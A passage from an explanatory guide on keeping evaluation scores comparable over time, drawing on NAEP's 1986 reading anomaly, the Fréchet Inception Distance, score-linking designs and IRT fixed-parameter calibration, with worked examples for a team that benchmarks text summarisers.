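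NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded from the results that the decline probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reported that the new analysis still showed a slight fall between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, followed by a return to the 1984 level. The researchers still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP again left those results out of its trend report. The 1988 experiment is much better evidence than either side's argument about curricula, but it measured the design's effect two years late, so it can't establish exactly what the 1986 pupils would have scored on the old test.

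The report's conclusion became a rule in educational testing, which the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits to Albert Beaton: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The rule covers how a test is given as well as its questions, since the questions had stayed the same in 1986. NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008) explains that the programme now keeps the questions that measure change in identical test forms, with identical timing, and replaces only a limited number of question blocks after each round. A team could make the 1986 mistake by sending its frozen judge ten summaries per call instead of one, even if the model, rubric and summaries stayed the same.

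### The Fréchet Inception Distance

A measure can also stay fixed and gradually become misleading. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. This judge changes throughout training, and every model has its own, so its scores can't show which of two generators is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures all generators with one frozen network.

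To compute it, researchers pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs in the ImageNet collection. They take 2,048 numbers per image from its last pooling layer, then calculate the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these numbers for each set. *Near-Term Quantum-Classical Associative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives the distance between the real images, r, and the generated ones, g, as

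FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower distance is better. With a single number per image, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)². If real images have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.05 gets 0.15² = 0.0225. FID thus penalises a generator whose images look plausible but vary too little.

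Freezing the network wasn't enough to make scores comparable. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) specifies the usual weights file, dated 28 August 2016, along with an input size of 299 × 299 pixels and the image resizing method. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) warns that scores can vary greatly with the resizing method, the software library and the library's version.

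The features were a deeper problem, because Inception-v3 had learned to recognise ImageNet's categories, which suit some kinds of image better than others. *F?D* (2023) cites evidence that ImageNet objects in the background of a portrait strongly affect FID, although they have little to do with how realistic the face is. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* adds that researchers developed most such metrics when generated images were much worse. By 2023, people were rating images from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, as more realistic than one would expect from their FID.

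One proposed remedy keeps the formula but replaces Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained on images without category labels. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) argues that this only partly removes the bias towards familiar kinds of image and needs much more computation. DINOv2 is also not always better. In *Anomaly Score* (2023), the correlation with how often people mistook generated images for real ones was −0.71 using Inception-v3 and −0.54 using DINOv2, where −1 would be ideal. However, the paper also notes that Inception-v3 does poorly on generators trained on ImageNet.

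FID is still widely used, and some researchers now report the DINOv2 distance alongside it. The two distances have different scales, so a new DINOv2 score can't continue an old FID series. But both require only images, so anyone who saved an old generator's images can compute its DINOv2 distance.

### Changing to a new reference

The summariser team should start while the old reference still works. Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, describes three overlap designs for NAEP, which he calls bronze, silver and gold. Applied to a generator, they would work as follows:

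| Design | What the team runs | What remains if the references disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | A few old items inside the new reference | At best, a rough trend on the old items |
| Silver | Both full references at the changeover | The old series up to that point and the new one after it |
| Gold | Both full references at two points in time | Two series that each measure the same period of change |

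The gold design is worth the extra effort for a major change because it can show whether the old and new references agree about progress. Suppose the old reference rises from 82 to 85 between two releases while the new one falls from 60 to 57. If the team measured only the second release on both references, it would see 85 and 57 but not that the scores had moved in opposite directions.

In practice, the changeover has five steps:

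1. Check the new reference against fresh human labels, and freeze every part of it.
2. Run both references on each new summariser for at least two releases.
3. Measure several past summarisers on the new reference, from weak to strong.
4. Publish both series for the overlap period, with a label on each.
5. Mark the break on the chart, and do not join the two lines.

Stored summaries are enough for step 3 if only the judge or the labels are new. If the new reference contains new posts, the team needs working copies of the past summarisers.

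NAEP followed a similar procedure when it updated its long-term series in 2004. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, explains that NAEP collected one set of data under the old procedures and another under the new ones. The results differed by only a few points, so NAEP continued the series and reported both sets of results on the existing scale. When it made larger changes to the mathematics test for 17- and 18-year-olds in 2005, it broke the series and replaced the 0–500 scale with one from 0 to 300. The different range makes it harder for readers to connect the two series by mistake. Ho criticises charts that show the old and new results as two points, one above the other, because they imply that moving one line up or down would join the series correctly.

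### Linking by mean and spread

Sometimes the team needs an approximate conversion, perhaps because it has lost an old summariser and can't measure it again. Suppose it has measured five past releases on both references:

| Release | Old reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 42 |
| 3 | 79 | 54 |
| 5 | 82 | 66 |
| 6 | 85 | 60 |
| 8 | 91 | 78 |

The old scores have a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 6, and the new ones have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. A link by mean and spread places a score the same number of standard deviations from the mean on both scales:

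new = 60 + (12 / 6) × (old − 82).

If the lost release scored 85 on the old reference, it was half a standard deviation above the mean, so its estimated score on the new one is 60 + 2 × 3 = 66. But release 6 also scored 85 on the old reference, and it scored 60 on the new one. The link describes the group of releases better than it describes any single release.

The typical size of such errors is 12 × √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two references. In the example, r is 0.95, so the typical error is 3.8 points. If r were 0.5, it would be 12 points, no better than assigning every release the average score of 60. The conversion formula produces a score even if the two references have nothing in common, so the team should publish the correlation with the link.

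A link is also unreliable outside the range of the releases used to estimate it. An old score of 97 converts to 90, but no measured release scored above 91 on the old reference. The problem is worse near the ceiling, where old scores of 98 and 99 convert to 92 and 94, although the two summarisers might score 20 points apart on the new reference. Leakage also distorts converted scores. If the team estimates the link on early releases and then converts the inflated score of a release that trained on the old items, the converted score is inflated too.

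Five releases is a small sample, so the team should prefer a direct measurement whenever it can still run the old summariser. Simple conversions between judge versions also failed in Zhang and Yang's tests, which is another reason for caution. If the team has to link through several references in succession, it should add up the uncertainty from each link. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method for tests that constantly gain new questions, such as the Duolingo English Test. The method carries the uncertainty of each link into the later results instead of treating the conversion as exact.

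### Adding items without moving the old scale

A team can also extend a reference gradually. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, apply *fixed-parameter calibration*, a standard technique in educational testing, to benchmarks for language models. It relies on item response theory, which estimates a model's ability and each question's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With a single kind of ability, θ, the probability of a correct answer is

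P = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ + d)),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and a higher d makes it easier. Habba and colleagues use several kinds of ability at once, so θ and a become lists of numbers.

The method first estimates these values for one dataset from the answers of many reference models, then chooses a representative set of its questions as anchors. When a new dataset is added, the reference models answer it too. The method estimates a and d for the new questions but keeps the anchors' values fixed, which places the new questions on the existing ability scale without changing old scores. For example, if models with ability 0 get a new question right 27% of the time and models with ability 1 do so 62% of the time, then d ≈ −1 and a ≈ 1.5.

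The usual alternative is to re-estimate everything whenever a new dataset arrives. This takes more work each time and shifts the scale, so earlier ability estimates are no longer comparable with later ones.

Habba and colleagues tested the method on answers from 395 models to six datasets and from 428 models to the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. With 100 anchors per dataset, it predicted a model's full score to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error did not build up as more datasets were added. Its advantage over a random sample of questions was modest. On the six datasets, its rank correlation with the full results at 100 questions was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for random sampling. On MMLU, both reached 0.98.

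Choosing only the questions that best separated strong from weak models gave much larger errors, because those questions covered too narrow a range. On the six datasets, 25 reference models were too few for stable results, and the method became reliable at roughly 100. Few teams have that many past generators, though a team with a question-based benchmark could use public models instead. A team scoring summaries from 1 to 10 would also need a different formula, since this one covers only right and wrong answers.

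The experiments added existing datasets in random order, so they did not test how the method copes with anchors that leak over several years. If models have memorised the anchors, their estimated ability will be too high, and new questions will look harder than they are. Scores based on the new questions would then be inflated too. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) explains that exam boards keep adding questions because past examinees share the old ones, which then look easier than they are. Examinees answer the new questions alongside established ones, and only the established ones count towards their score. The summariser team could run new items for two releases before counting them, much as Zwick and colleagues recommended for NAEP.

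### Keeping one reference or renewing part of it

Keeping the same reference for years lets researchers compare the first generator directly with the latest, without a chain of conversions. But the reference's flaws also remain, and its items become outdated. Haertel explains that NAEP's long-term science series ended after 1999 because its content was seriously out of date and nobody knew how to write comparable replacements.

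Ho favours gradual renewal. In his design, neighbouring rounds of a test share questions, and new questions replace old ones over time. The aim is to make comparisons sound within any window of four to eight years, rather than to tie every result to the first year. He compares this with a consumer price index, which can replace rotary phones with mobile phones and still track inflation. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) also recommends small, regular revisions. The drawback is that a score of 70 may change meaning. Ho accepts this for NAEP, which never reports individual pupils' scores, but it is a serious problem for a team with a fixed publishing threshold.

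Suppose the team replaces 100 of its 400 items every year, so that neighbouring years share 300. If each yearly link has an independent standard error of 0.8 points, comparing the first year with the tenth combines nine links and has a standard error of 0.8 × √9 = 2.4 points. A separate core of 200 items that never changes would allow a direct comparison. Its standard error would be about 2.1 points, assuming paired differences with a standard deviation of 30, and wouldn't grow with the number of renewals.

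Most teams should renew part of the main reference on a schedule and keep a small core unchanged, using it perhaps once a year. NAEP has long run an updated main assessment beside a more stable long-term one. The two assessments' results do not quite match, and a team should expect the same from its own measures, because the core measures the original task while the main reference follows the current one. Language models change much faster than school curricula, so the team should base its renewal schedule on the number of releases instead of copying Ho's four to eight years. It should also set the conditions for an early replacement in advance, as it does for its release gates.
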